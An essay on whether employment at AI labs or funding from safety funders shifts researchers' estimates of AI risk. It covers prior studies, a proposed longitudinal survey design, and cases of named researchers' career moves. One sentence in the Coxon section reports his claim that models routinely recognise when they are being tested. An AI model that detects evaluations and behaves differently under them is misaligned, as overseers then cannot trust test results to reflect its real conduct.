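Michaely and Womack then compared each bank's "buy" advice on clients' shares with its "buy" advice on other companies' shares. The advice on clients did worse at 12 of 14 banks, so the result was not due to some banks having poor analysts. They could also test whether privileged access made analysts better informed. A bank that has examined a client's books should know more about it than its rivals do, but its advice was less accurate than theirs.

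But this did not settle why the advice was biased. Companies might choose the bank whose analyst already thinks most highly of them, so that the enthusiasm comes before the fee. Michaely and Womack wrote that their evidence could not decisively separate such selection from a conflict of interest. They asked 26 people in the business which explanation was right, and 23 chose conflict of interest, including 10 of the 13 investment bankers. The bankers' answers are more credible because they went against the bankers' own interests, but they are still opinions about other people's motives.

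O'Brien, McNichols and Lin (2005), in *Analyst Impartiality and Investment Banking Relationships*, compared how quickly analysts changed their recommendations. Analysts whose banks had a company as a client were slower to downgrade it. A company can pick an analyst who likes it, but it is harder to pick one who will be slow to react to bad news two years later, so a slow downgrade is better evidence of influence than a favorable recommendation is. But an analyst who began with a very high opinion of the company would need more bad news to give it up, even without any influence from the bank. The same test could be run on AI researchers. After a lab has a serious safety failure, one could check whether its own staff revise their opinion of it later than outsiders who had thought equally well of it.

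Anyone could check the analysts' advice against the outcome a year later. A study of AI researchers would have to rely instead on short-range forecasts and on comparisons of how researchers judge their own lab's safeguards and a rival's.

Evidence about economists points more towards selection. For *Political Language in Economics*, Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2022) collected records of the political donations and petition signatures of 2,471 economists, and trained a program to predict from the wording of an economist's papers whether that economist leaned left or right. Given one left-leaning and one right-leaning economist who were not in the training data, the program correctly identified which was which about 70% of the time. They then applied it to other economists.

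Economists were sorted by politics, with those in finance and macroeconomics leaning further right than average and labour economists further left. Their findings also matched their politics. Among studies of how much people reduce their taxable income when taxes rise, going from the most left-wing authors to the most right-wing would lower the best top tax rate under a standard formula from 84% to 58%.

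To see whether economists' politics changed during their careers, Jelveh and colleagues divided each economist's papers into an earlier and a later half and used a program to predict their politics from the phrases in each. The two predictions were closely related, which is evidence against the idea that economists' own results gradually convert them. It also suggests that much of the difference between fields was there from the start, although supervisors could have shaped a student's politics before the first paper. Writers also tend to reuse phrases, so this method may make their politics look more constant than they are. Jelveh and colleagues do not claim to have established causation.

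A similar program, trained on researchers who have answered a survey, could estimate the views on AI risk of those who never have. It would be most useful for estimating what people thought years ago, and much less useful for tracking their views after they join a lab, where they publish less and the employer may edit what they write.

### A study of AI researchers

The most practical study would follow people who are about to choose their first or second job. It could recruit final-year PhD students and postdocs in machine learning, as well as people applying for jobs at frontier labs or grants from safety funders. Some would join labs, some would take safety grants and others would do neither. An independent university team should run the study with money from more than one kind of funder, and promise participants that no employer or grantmaker will see their individual answers.

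The first survey should come at least a year before participants expect to apply for anything. A second, six months later, would show whether their views were already changing. The team would survey participants again when they have accepted an offer but not yet started, and then six, 12 and 24 months into the job. It would survey everyone else on the same dates. It would also keep following people who change jobs again, to see whether changes in their views last.

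Each survey would ask for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster by a fixed date. The wording would stay the same across surveys, since small changes can double the answers. Participants would also make forecasts that someone can check within a year, and rate the safeguards of several labs, including any they might join. A few questions should concern matters in which no employer has a stake. At each survey, the team would tell a random half of the participants that it might publish their answers under their names, and the rest would answer in confidence.

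Suppose that lab staff a year into the job publicly put the risk from AI at 15% on average, and that comparable outsiders put it at 12% throughout. Self-selection and funding influence predict different histories for the staff's estimates.

| What produced the lab staff's 15% | A year before applying | A year into the job, in confidence | A year into the job, under their name | A year after leaving |
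|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Influence on belief, through interests or colleagues | 20% | 15% | 15% | Between 15% and 20% |
| Influence on belief, through better evidence | 20% | 15% | 15% | 15%, with more accurate forecasts |
| Influence on speech alone | 20% | 20% | 15% | 20% |

The same table would work for a safety funder with the changes reversed. With selective exit, the average for current staff would fall, but individuals' answers would not. Real results would probably be mixed. For example, answers might start at 20% and later be 17% in confidence and 15% in public. If outsiders' answers had not changed, about three points of that fall would be a change in belief and two a change in what researchers say publicly.

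The number of participants depends mainly on how much individual answers jump around. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of δ points, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each of two equal groups needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ²

people, where σ is the standard deviation of the change in a person's answer. Estimates of AI risk vary enormously between people, so take a standard deviation of 25 points within each survey. If the correlation between a person's answers in two surveys is 0.7, then σ² = 2 × 25² × (1 − 0.7) = 375, and a 5-point shift requires

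n = 2 × 7.84 × 375 ÷ 25 ≈ 235

joiners and 235 stayers.

| Correlation between a person's two answers | Standard deviation of the change | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 points | about 390 |
| 0.7 | 19 points | about 235 |
| 0.9 | 11 points | about 80 |

A small pilot survey could measure this correlation before anyone pays for the full study. Stayers are easier to find than joiners, so the study could recruit four stayers for each joiner, and about 147 joiners and 588 stayers would then be enough. If 30% dropped out, the team would need to start with 210 future joiners and 840 stayers.

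It would be hard to find 210 people before they join a lab. Miserocchi and colleagues report that 11% of recent computer science PhD graduates in their data worked at one of the six large technology firms three years later. At that rate, the team would have to recruit about 1,900 students. If only 3% went to frontier labs, it would need 7,000. The team could instead recruit people when a lab invites them to a final interview. If 30% of them ended up at a lab, 700 would be enough, but the first survey would come too late to catch any change of view that led them to apply.

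The sample for a safety funder would need about 210 more future grantees, and the same stayers could serve as their comparison group. The test of speech would need a larger sample, about 470 joiners (235 in each half), to detect a 5-point difference between named and confidential answers under the same assumptions.

A study that followed only 50 joiners and 200 stayers could reliably detect a shift of about 8.6 points or more. That would be just enough to detect the 9-point influence in the lab example, but the study would probably miss a 5-point influence.

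## Researchers whose views are on record before and after a move

Some of the records such a study would need already exist. Two teams have surveyed AI experts more than once, and several well-known researchers stated their views publicly both before and after changing employers.

### Surveys that return to the same people

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine learning researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues wrote to all 352 respondents again in 2019 and reported the results in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They received 84 replies and could match 49 of them to the same person's earlier forecast. The year by which this group thought such machines had a 50% chance of existing moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, the difference was not statistically significant.

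Zhang and colleagues also surveyed researchers who had not taken part in 2016. They gave an even chance by 2060, close to the full 2016 sample's 2058, although they were considering a slightly easier milestone. Comparing the two samples suggests that opinion hardly changed, but the people who answered both surveys had put the date back by 14 years. That shift may have been chance, but comparing different samples can also hide real changes of mind.

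These forecasts are now mostly of historical interest, since researchers made them well before ChatGPT. They also include little about danger. In 2019, the median respondent gave a 2% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, compared with 5% in 2016. But the 2019 figure combines returning and new respondents, so readers can't tell from it whether any individual had become less worried.

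The results also do not show how changing employers affects researchers' views, because the comparison treats the 49 people as a single group. If one in ten had moved from a university to a company in those three years, there would have been only about five to study. Among the new respondents, working in academia rather than industry did not significantly predict when they expected human-level AI.

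In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, started a much larger panel that asks experts for forecasts about AI roughly every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 339 computer scientists, economists, AI industry employees and policy researchers. Differences between the four groups were small and rarely statistically significant.

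In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question to its panel for the first time, about nine months after originally asking it. Panellists rated AI's likely impact on society by 2040 on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and the rise of humans at level 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The average among superforecasters, whom the institute did not select for having jobs in AI, rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89.

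A researcher who joined a frontier lab during those months and raised their answer by 0.2 would therefore have changed only as much as the other experts did on average. Individual answers also changed much more than the averages suggest. 15% of participants rose by more than a full level, and 11% fell by more than one. Few of them can have changed employer in nine months, so a large change in one person's view after a move is weak evidence that the move caused it.

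The scale measures impact rather than danger, but the method would work equally well for questions about risk. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that asking the same experts again may help distinguish genuine changes of mind from noise.

The panel does not yet link changes in view to changes in job or funding. Murphy and colleagues recorded each expert's main employer at enrolment, but the institute's results for the repeated question don't separate out people who have since changed employers. Murphy and colleagues also classed experts as affiliated with effective altruism if they or their employers had ever had funding ties to the movement, if they endorsed it, or if they worked on AI safety. This label can't separate the effect of money from the effect of prior views, because a sceptic with a grant and a worried researcher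 without one could both get it.

The panel also shows how strongly views and employers can affect who answers a survey. People with this affiliation made up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents to the first survey. Staff of the leading AI labs made up 18% of those invited but 8% of respondents. If the two pools are comparable, affiliated experts were about 2.4 times as likely to take part as other experts, and lab staff about 40% as likely as people elsewhere. Murphy and colleagues adjusted for this by giving lab staff more weight and affiliated experts less, which hardly changed the overall results.

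Weighting doesn't increase the number of people researchers can follow, however. If 3% of the 339 experts joined a frontier lab in a year, the panel would include about ten joiners, far fewer than the 235 needed to detect a five-point shift in the earlier example.

### A poll before and after a talk

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave a talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience's views changed over about an hour.

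Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that AI companies could proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average was 50.5% before the event and 56.9% after. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2%.

Of the 40.7-point gap when the audience left, 34.3 points, or about 84%, were already there when people arrived. An exit poll alone could have made Soares seem very persuasive. Many people presumably came because the title matched their fears. But self-selection may not explain all of the initial gap, since most of the audience were not AI researchers, the 2023 question did not mention unimpeded companies, and AI had advanced a great deal since then.

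The remaining 6.4 points probably come from the event, because little other news could have reached the audience in an hour. Some people may have raised their answers because they felt they were expected to, though the poll was anonymous. Another 40 people answered only the first poll. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise would be 4.4 points.

How much people changed depended on what they already knew.

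| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Only two of the self-described experts changed their answers, so their average fall means very little. The larger changes among newcomers fit evidence from bargaining experiments that a role matters more when people take it on before they examine the case.

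### From a safety funder to a lab

A researcher's career can be followed for years, but it has no comparison group. It is most informative when the researcher answered the same question on known dates before and after a move. If the answer stayed the same, that suggests selection. If it changed before the move, that suggests the new view prompted the move. If it changed afterwards, either funding influence or learning could explain it.

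In April 2021, while working at the funder Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith published a report estimating about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%. In November 2025, after leaving Open Philanthropy but before starting at Anthropic, he wrote that AI had a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. The 2025 statement is less precise and has no end date, but it is compatible with his 2022 estimate.

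Carlsmith joined Anthropic without first deciding that AI was safe, which is evidence that something other than low concern led him there. His estimate of AI risk had roughly doubled while a safety funder was paying him to study the question. That increase could reflect new evidence, his colleagues' opinions or both. All of these figures predate his first day at Anthropic, so they can't show how working there has affected his views.

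Carlsmith expected his job at Anthropic to put pressure on his judgement. He called people "quite epistemically permeable", meaning that they readily absorb the opinions around them, and worried that the company might be an echo chamber. He planned to accept shares and consider giving them up later. Anthropic agreed that he could write about AI without its approval, except about his own work there, but he acknowledged that informal pressure could still affect what he said.

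One Anthropic employee replied that holding shares had hardly any effect on their decisions, but that their social environment and secure, prestigious job created pressure. Another commenter pointed out that people can't observe everything that influences them. Carlsmith's post offers a better test than either opinion, because he wrote in it that he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical Anthropic employee. If he and his colleagues answered the same questions every year, anyone could see whether that difference shrank and whose views had changed.

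Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and helped run it until July 2023, according to Open Philanthropy's *Holden Karnofsky is leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*. He wrote in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that he was leaving because his work no longer involved much grantmaking. He spent part of 2024 at Carnegie, a think tank, and joined Anthropic in early 2025.

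In September 2024, while at Carnegie, Karnofsky argued for "if-then commitments", under which a company promises specific safeguards if its AI reaches a dangerous capability, and delays development if necessary to put them in place. After joining Anthropic, he told Robert Wiblin that he would not decide whether to pause based on a capability threshold alone. He would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If its intentions were unclear, his decision would depend heavily on whether a pause would persuade governments or other companies to act. He stressed that he was not speaking for Anthropic.

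Anthropic later moved its safety policy away from hard commitments, and Karnofsky took significant responsibility for the change. This could reflect the influence of an employer that would lose business by pausing alone, or a conclusion anyone might reach after watching competitors decline to make similar promises. The two statements are not strictly contradictory, since both make good safeguards a condition for going ahead.

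Karnofsky's case is especially hard to interpret because he was already married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. His household had a stake in the company years before he worked there, so his views from 2024 are not free of that influence. They also concern what a company should do, and he could have changed his mind about that without changing his estimate of the risk.

### Out of the labs

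Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, worked for Google from 2013 until May 2023. In 2015 he told the *New Yorker* that he expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070. In March 2023, while still at Google, he told CBS that general-purpose AI might be 20 years away or less, and that it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity. In December 2024 he put the chance of extinction within three decades at 10% to 20%.

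Hinton's view of how soon such AI would arrive therefore changed before he resigned, so the change is a plausible reason for his leaving. He attributed it largely to the progress of language models. His view changed while Google was paying him, although simple financial interest would be expected to make him more reassuring. His age was another reason to leave, since he was 75 and said it was time to retire.

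Fortune (2026) reports that Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about AI risk. He said at the time that he wanted to discuss the dangers without considering how his words affected Google, and that the company had acted very responsibly. By his own account, the job had affected what he felt able to say, or at least what he had to think about before saying it.

Geoffrey Hinton's interviews show why statements made at the time are better evidence than later recollections. In March 2023, he recalled having until recently expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years. About five weeks later, he told the *New York Times* that he had thought it was 30 to 50 years away or even longer. His forecast in a 2015 interview was at least 55 years. The questions may have differed slightly, but an analyst who used the March recollection would find a smaller change of mind than one who used the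 2015 interview.

Daniel Kokotajlo's views changed much less around his departure. In November 2023, while at OpenAI, he took part in a written debate about when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. His median estimate was four years, which meant 2027. Two months after resigning in April 2024, he gave the same year for a similar milestone, telling the *New York Times* that there was a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2027.

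Kokotajlo does not seem to have adopted his forecast to suit life outside OpenAI. He said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He told the *Times* that there was a 70% chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity, somewhat below the 80% that Scott Alexander attributed to him in 2026. Both figures date from after he left, so they can't show whether OpenAI had made him more or less worried.

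The other two participants in the debate were Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, who forecast 13 years, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, a research group that got most of its funding from Open Philanthropy, who forecast 40. Open Philanthropy was therefore supporting two people whose forecasts were 27 years apart, which would be unlikely if it selected only for belief in imminent AI.

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years there, most recently as senior adviser on preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI). He had led a widely read report on the malicious uses of AI in February 2018, before he joined, so his concern about misuse did not come from OpenAI. When he left, he wrote that neither OpenAI, nor any other frontier lab, nor the world was ready for AGI. He thought OpenAI's leaders would largely agree.

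Brundage wrote that it was hard to be impartial about an organisation while working there, and that although he had tried, he was sure there had been some bias. He also found it hard to publish on everything he considered important because so many people at OpenAI reviewed its output. In March 2025, after leaving, he publicly accused the company of rewriting the history of its approach to safety. He may have held that view for years or become more critical after he left, but his complaint about reviews suggests that the job had at least limited what he published.

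Jacob Coxon's position is harder to trace. He trained AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic for about three years before resigning in September 2026. Coxon considered neither company responsible, Nolan reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). He later told the BBC that AI had "a strong chance" of ending humanity in the near term unless development slowed soon, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026).

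None of these statements dates from before Coxon worked at a lab. He may have arrived worried and run out of patience, or become worried because of what he saw there. He told Axios that models now routinely recognise when someone is testing them, which would support the second explanation. But he also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that the pressure to race would make it do so later.

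Coxon argued that he no longer had a reason to inflate Anthropic's value, since he left after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which could lose value if governments heeded his warning. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* adds that he was leaving the industry altogether, so he was not trying to please a new AI employer. This is good evidence against a financial motive for alarm, but it is much less informative about the influence of his colleagues, many of whom he described as frightened too.

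Two of those colleagues said similar things without resigning. Evan Hubinger publicly backed Coxon, and Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote that AI developers believed their technology could cause human extinction. So Coxon probably did not have to leave Anthropic to say that AI might kill everyone. Marks added that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. This may be because they had learned more, but many of them also joined when Anthropic was recruiting mainly from the AI safety community.

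### From grants to a start-up

In April 2025 three researchers from Epoch AI, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, launched Mechanize, a company with the stated aim of automating all work. Some people in the AI safety community were angry that a group supported by a safety funder had produced a business for speeding up AI.

Barnett had rejected some of that community's main arguments before Mechanize was founded. In an October 2023 essay, he argued that language models' grasp of human values was evidence that one part of the alignment problem was easier than Yudkowsky's institute had expected. The prospect of running Mechanize is therefore unlikely to have produced his disagreement.

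Erdil's forecast did change. In November 2023 his median estimate was 40 years, which implied that AI would be able to do almost all remote jobs by about 2063. Around the launch of Mechanize, he expected the full automation of remote work by about 2045. A start-up that sells automation benefits if investors think it will arrive soon, so self-interest could explain why his forecast moved earlier. But AI had also improved rapidly in the 17 months between the two forecasts, and even 2045 was far later than the leaders of frontier labs were predicting.

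The timing is also unclear, because Erdil could have changed his forecast well before he thought of starting a company. Epoch also did not depend entirely on philanthropy beforehand, since OpenAI had paid it to develop FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI.

### The cases side by side

| Person and move | View before | View after | What else changed | What the record supports |
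|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, funder to Anthropic | Risk about 5% (2021), above 10% (2022) | "Double-digit" risk (2025, just before starting) | AI progress | Selection; no test yet of the lab's influence |
| Karnofsky, funder to think tank to Anthropic | Pause if safeguards are not ready (2024) | In unclear cases, it depends on what a pause would achieve (2025) | Rivals' behaviour; existing family stake | Influence or learning |
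| Hinton, out of Google | Human-level AI after 2070 (2015), perhaps within 20 years (March 2023) | Extinction risk 10–20% (2024) | Better language models; retirement | Changed view helped to prompt the move |
| Kokotajlo, out of OpenAI | Most remote jobs automatable by about 2027 (2023) | Even chance of general AI by 2027 (2024) | Loss of trust in OpenAI | Steady forecast; selective exit |
| Brundage, out of OpenAI | Warned of misuse (2018) | No lab is ready (2024) | More freedom to publish | Early concern; some influence on speech |
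| Coxon, out of Anthropic | No dated view from before the labs | "Strong chance" of extinction without a slowdown (2026) | Recent safety incidents | Selective exit; source of the worry unclear |
| Erdil, Epoch to Mechanize | Remote jobs automatable by about 2063 (2023) | About 2045 (2025) | Rapid AI progress | News, learning or influence |

Only Kokotajlo and Erdil answered nearly the same question before and after moving, and both predicted when powerful AI would arrive, not how dangerous it would be. Carlsmith's estimates concern danger, but they all predate his new job. The most direct evidence that employers affected these people is what Hinton and Brundage said about their own freedom to speak. Such admissions are more believable than denials because they are embarrassing, though someone leaving a company also has reason to explain why they did not speak sooner.

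### Why famous moves mislead

Journalists and readers notice a change of mind much more when it is announced in a resignation post than when it happens gradually at a lab. A researcher who slowly became less worried there would have no reason to post anything. Fortune reports that Coxon's resignation post passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's announcement on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days.

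Suppose 100 researchers join a lab. Ten raise their estimates of the risk by 20 points and resign in public, 60 lower theirs by 5 points and stay, and 30 don't change. The average estimate falls by 1 point:

(10 × 20 − 60 × 5) ÷ 100 = −1.

Yet anyone who knew only about the resignations would think that working at a lab makes people far more alarmed. The public record can also mislead in the other direction. If ten researchers on safety grants stop worrying about AI risk and take jobs at banks, hardly anyone will hear about it, and it will seem that researchers in the field never change their minds.

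Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* reports that Sharma, who had led a safety team at Anthropic since 2023 or soon after, wrote in his widely read resignation letter that employees constantly faced pressure to put aside what mattered most. He also wrote that the world was in peril from bioweapons and other connected crises, not just AI. The letter is evidence that he felt pressure, but it doesn't show whether his estimate of AI risk had changed.

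Famous researchers are also less exposed to an employer's influence than their colleagues. Hinton could retire, and Carlsmith had published his main arguments before Anthropic hired him. A 25-year-old with few savings, no published views and a work visa tied to the job is much more exposed. If jobs mostly change the minds of people like that, the best-documented cases will make employers seem less influential than they are.

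A fairer sample would start with a list that does not depend on what anyone later said or did, such as everyone who published an AI safety paper in 2023. Someone could then look up their earlier statements and ask everyone on the list the same questions again, including those who had changed jobs without announcing it publicly.

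## What each explanation implies for trusting stated views

Most readers see a researcher's estimate of AI risk without knowing what the researcher thought before taking a job or grant. How much they should trust the estimate depends on whether the money changed the researcher's mind and, if it did, whether evidence played any part in the change.

### From the cause of a belief to its value as evidence

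People who dismiss a worried researcher because a safety funder pays them are relying on something like this argument:

1. Dana thinks AI is very dangerous because a safety funder pays Dana's salary.
2. The salary would have had this effect whether or not AI is very dangerous.
3. If someone would hold an opinion whether or not it was true, the fact that they hold it is no evidence that it is true.
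4. So Dana's opinion gives nobody else a reason to worry about AI.

The same argument works against a lab researcher who thinks AI is safe. Step 3 is hard to dispute, but steps 1 and 2 are factual claims. If Dana was worried before the funder got involved, step 1 is false. If Dana became worried after seeing alarming test results through the job, step 1 is true but step 2 is false, because the tests would probably have gone differently if AI were safer.

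Step 2 can also be partly true. Suppose that 60% of careful researchers would end up worried if AI were very dangerous, and 20% if it were not. A careful researcher is then three times as likely to be worried if AI is very dangerous. Learning that one is worried therefore triples the odds that it is, so a reader who began at 20% (odds of 1 to 4) should move to about 43% (odds of 3 to 4). If a grant also persuades some people who would otherwise have been unworried, a worried grantee is weaker evidence.

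| Share of unworried grantees whom the money persuades | Worried if AI is very dangerous | Worried if it is not | Reader's estimate after hearing from one worried grantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 20% | 43% |
| Half | 80% | 60% | 25% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 20% |

The grantee's opinion is uninformative only in the last row. In the middle row it is still weak evidence, and a grantee who stays unworried despite the money is as informative as an unworried researcher without funding. Either opinion should lower the reader's estimate from 20% to about 11%.

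### Ten worried researchers out of a hundred

Suppose that 100 researchers study the dangers of AI independently. Ten become worried, 90 do not, and a funder hires the ten to start an institute because they are worried. Their agreement adds no evidence to the original count of 10 in 100, because the funder selected them for it. A visitor who assumes the funder picked researchers at random may wrongly conclude that nearly everyone who studies the question becomes worried, since the chance of picking exactly those ten from the 100 at random is about one in 17 trillion. A company that hired ten of the other 90 would also have a unanimous staff, and their agreement would add no evidence either.

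The ten researchers' reasons are as good as they were before the funder offered a salary. If one of them had already found a flaw in a widely used safeguard, the flaw is still there. A reader who can follow the argument should give it the same weight as before, and may find it outweighs the opinions of 90 people who never noticed the flaw.

A reader who cannot follow the argument learns almost nothing about whether AI is dangerous from hearing that a hand-picked researcher is worried, even if that researcher is honest and unbiased. In a field of 100, a funder could almost certainly find one worried researcher whether or not AI was dangerous. The reader also needs to know the views of the researchers the funder passed over.

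Older forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive raise the same problem. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* reports that people working on AGI typically expected it about two decades sooner than other AI researchers did. Optimists were probably more drawn to the subject, though the specialists may also have known more. AI Impacts points out that this sorting creates a bias only when one group makes more than its share of the predictions. In a collection of 41 public statements made since 2000, 13 came from AGI researchers and 16 from other AI researchers, although AGI researchers were a much smaller group.

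A reader can correct for this by weighting each group by its size. Suppose AGI researchers expect human-level AI in 2040, other AI researchers expect it in 2060, and AGI researchers make up 5% of the total. Averaging the 29 statements gives 2051, but weighting the groups by size gives 2059.

Agreement is also weaker evidence when colleagues have copied one another. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers how a novice should choose between experts who disagree, and uses the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. If X and Y are two researchers who both accept a hypothesis H, the strength of their joint opinion as evidence is

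P(X and Y | H) ÷ P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) ÷ P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) ÷ P(Y | X and not H)].

If Y is equally likely to follow X whether H is true or false, the last bracket equals 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. With the earlier figures, two researchers who became worried independently should raise a reader's estimate from 20% to 69%. A worried researcher and a follower should raise it only to 43%.

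Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's agreement could count for something if the follower is good at choosing whom to follow. But such a follower would be more likely to agree with someone who was right, which is why the agreement would be evidence. When researchers absorb their opinions from colleagues at a lab or a safety nonprofit, whether their agreement counts for something depends on whether they would have noticed if those colleagues were wrong.

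### Correcting for a known shift

Influence requires a different correction. Suppose a funder hires ten researchers who each put the risk at 10%, and the job moves all of them to 30%. A reader who knows the size of this shift can subtract 20 points to recover the researchers' original estimate, so their stated views are still useful.

To correct for the shift, the reader also has to know how it works. Suppose another grantee of the same funder says 45%. If the job adds 20 points to everyone's estimate, this grantee started at 25%. If it multiplies everyone's odds by about 3.9, which would also move 10% to 30%, this grantee started at about 17%. If the job instead pulls everyone to 30%, no correction can recover their original views, because a grantee who started at 5% and one who started at 50% would both say 30%.

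Correcting for influence that never happened is a mistake too. If the funder had chosen ten people who already put the risk at 30%, subtracting 20 points would attribute to them an opinion none of them ever held. If they had instead moved from 10% to 30% because the job gave them better evidence, a reader should move towards 30% as well.

### When the cause of a belief is a reason to doubt it

Philosophers discuss a more general version of this problem. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose to study at Oxford rather than Harvard. He later noticed that Oxford graduates of his generation tended to accept the distinction between sentences true by meaning alone, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and sentences true because of facts about the world. Harvard graduates tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen found it disturbing that he seemed to hold his view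 because he had gone to Oxford.

A belief's cause need not be disturbing if it is also a good reason for the belief. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing a friend's baby is a boy because you remember that his name is Owen. Choosing Oxford gave Cohen no such reason for his belief. According to Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, White thinks discoveries like Cohen's should worry us only because they reveal that other intelligent people disagree, or would disagree.

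Vavova thinks disagreement is not the only reason for doubt. If a dictator brainwashed everybody, nobody would disagree, but people would still have a reason to doubt their beliefs. She imagines someone who reads data on pet therapy in an experiment and becomes convinced that it works. The experimenters then reveal that they used hidden cues to make half the participants misread the data, but won't say which half. The participant now has good reason to be less confident. Replying "Pet therapy works, and I believe it does, so luckily I wasn't in that half" would not help, because that reply relies on the belief in doubt.

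Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it does not rely on the belief in question or the arguments for it. By this standard, Dana can't dismiss the effect of a safety grant by saying that AI is dangerous, and a lab researcher can't dismiss the effect of shares by saying that the lab's safeguards are good.

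Cohen chose Oxford essentially on a whim, because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts, and not to be among people who shared his view. If students had self-selected, so that Oxford mainly attracted those who already accepted the distinction, they would have had much less reason to infer from the correlation between schools and opinions that the school had misled them. Similarly, a researcher who published the same estimate of AI risk before applying for any grant has little reason to think the grant influenced it. But that researcher should still give little weight to the agreement of everyone else on the funder's list.

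White worries that requiring independent support for our beliefs would lead to a very general scepticism. Vavova agrees that people shouldn't have to give up a belief just because they can't independently prove they are reliable. Her principle instead requires positive evidence of a mistake. Some critics of AI researchers in effect apply the stricter standard when they demand proof that money has had no influence. Hardly anyone could meet that standard. A professor with no outside funding, for example, can't prove that fear of ridicule played no part in a reassuring opinion about AI risk.

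The experiments that randomly assigned debaters and lawyers to sides give people whose jobs favour one side some positive evidence that they may be modestly biased towards it. But Vavova stresses that we generally can't correct for an influence without knowing how it has affected us. A lab employee who can't tell whether the company benefits more from alarm or from reassurance has reason to be less certain, but no obvious reason to move their estimate of the risk up or down.

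Doubts about what influenced an estimate can matter even if they don't change it. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, discusses "gray cases", in which someone can have reason to act on a worry about how they formed a belief without giving the belief up. A researcher unsure whether a salary had affected their judgement might keep their estimate but ask a critic paid by someone else to check it for errors.

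### Judging a researcher by who pays

Many logic textbooks would call it a fallacy to answer someone by alleging that their position comes from self-interest or dogmatic bias. Hitchcock's *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* describes this as the textbooks' standard account of the "circumstantial ad hominem". Palomar College's *Ad Hominem* accepts that we should guard against conflicts of interest in people who make decisions for us, but it calls an author's conflict an "irrelevant distraction" when we are deciding whether to accept an argument.

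When readers can check an argument, they don't need to trust the person making it. If a lab researcher publishes the data and code behind a claim that a safeguard works, other people can run the test themselves, and the researcher's shares in the lab don't affect the result. But *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?* distinguishes arguments from statements that a speaker asks others to accept on their say-so, and doubts about the speaker are a fair response to a statement. Estimates of extinction risk usually reach the public as statements, such as a newspaper report that an expert puts the risk at 20%, with no argument for readers to examine.

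A published argument may not help readers who lack the training to judge it. Goldman says novices often can't tell whether an expert's evidence is accurate or how strongly it supports the conclusion, but can more easily find information about the expert's interests. He thinks a novice with nothing else to go on is justified in trusting an expert who shows no sign of bias over one who is clearly biased. In disputes about AI, however, critics can usually find a motive on both sides.

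Goldman suggests that a novice can also look at whether each expert answers objections or ignores them, though a skilled debater can seem well informed without being so. Past predictions may be the best guide. Few people today could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, a novice can't judge a forecast of what AI models will do next year, but can check it when the year is over. A good record is a reason to trust a forecaster on similar questions, whoever paid for the forecasts.

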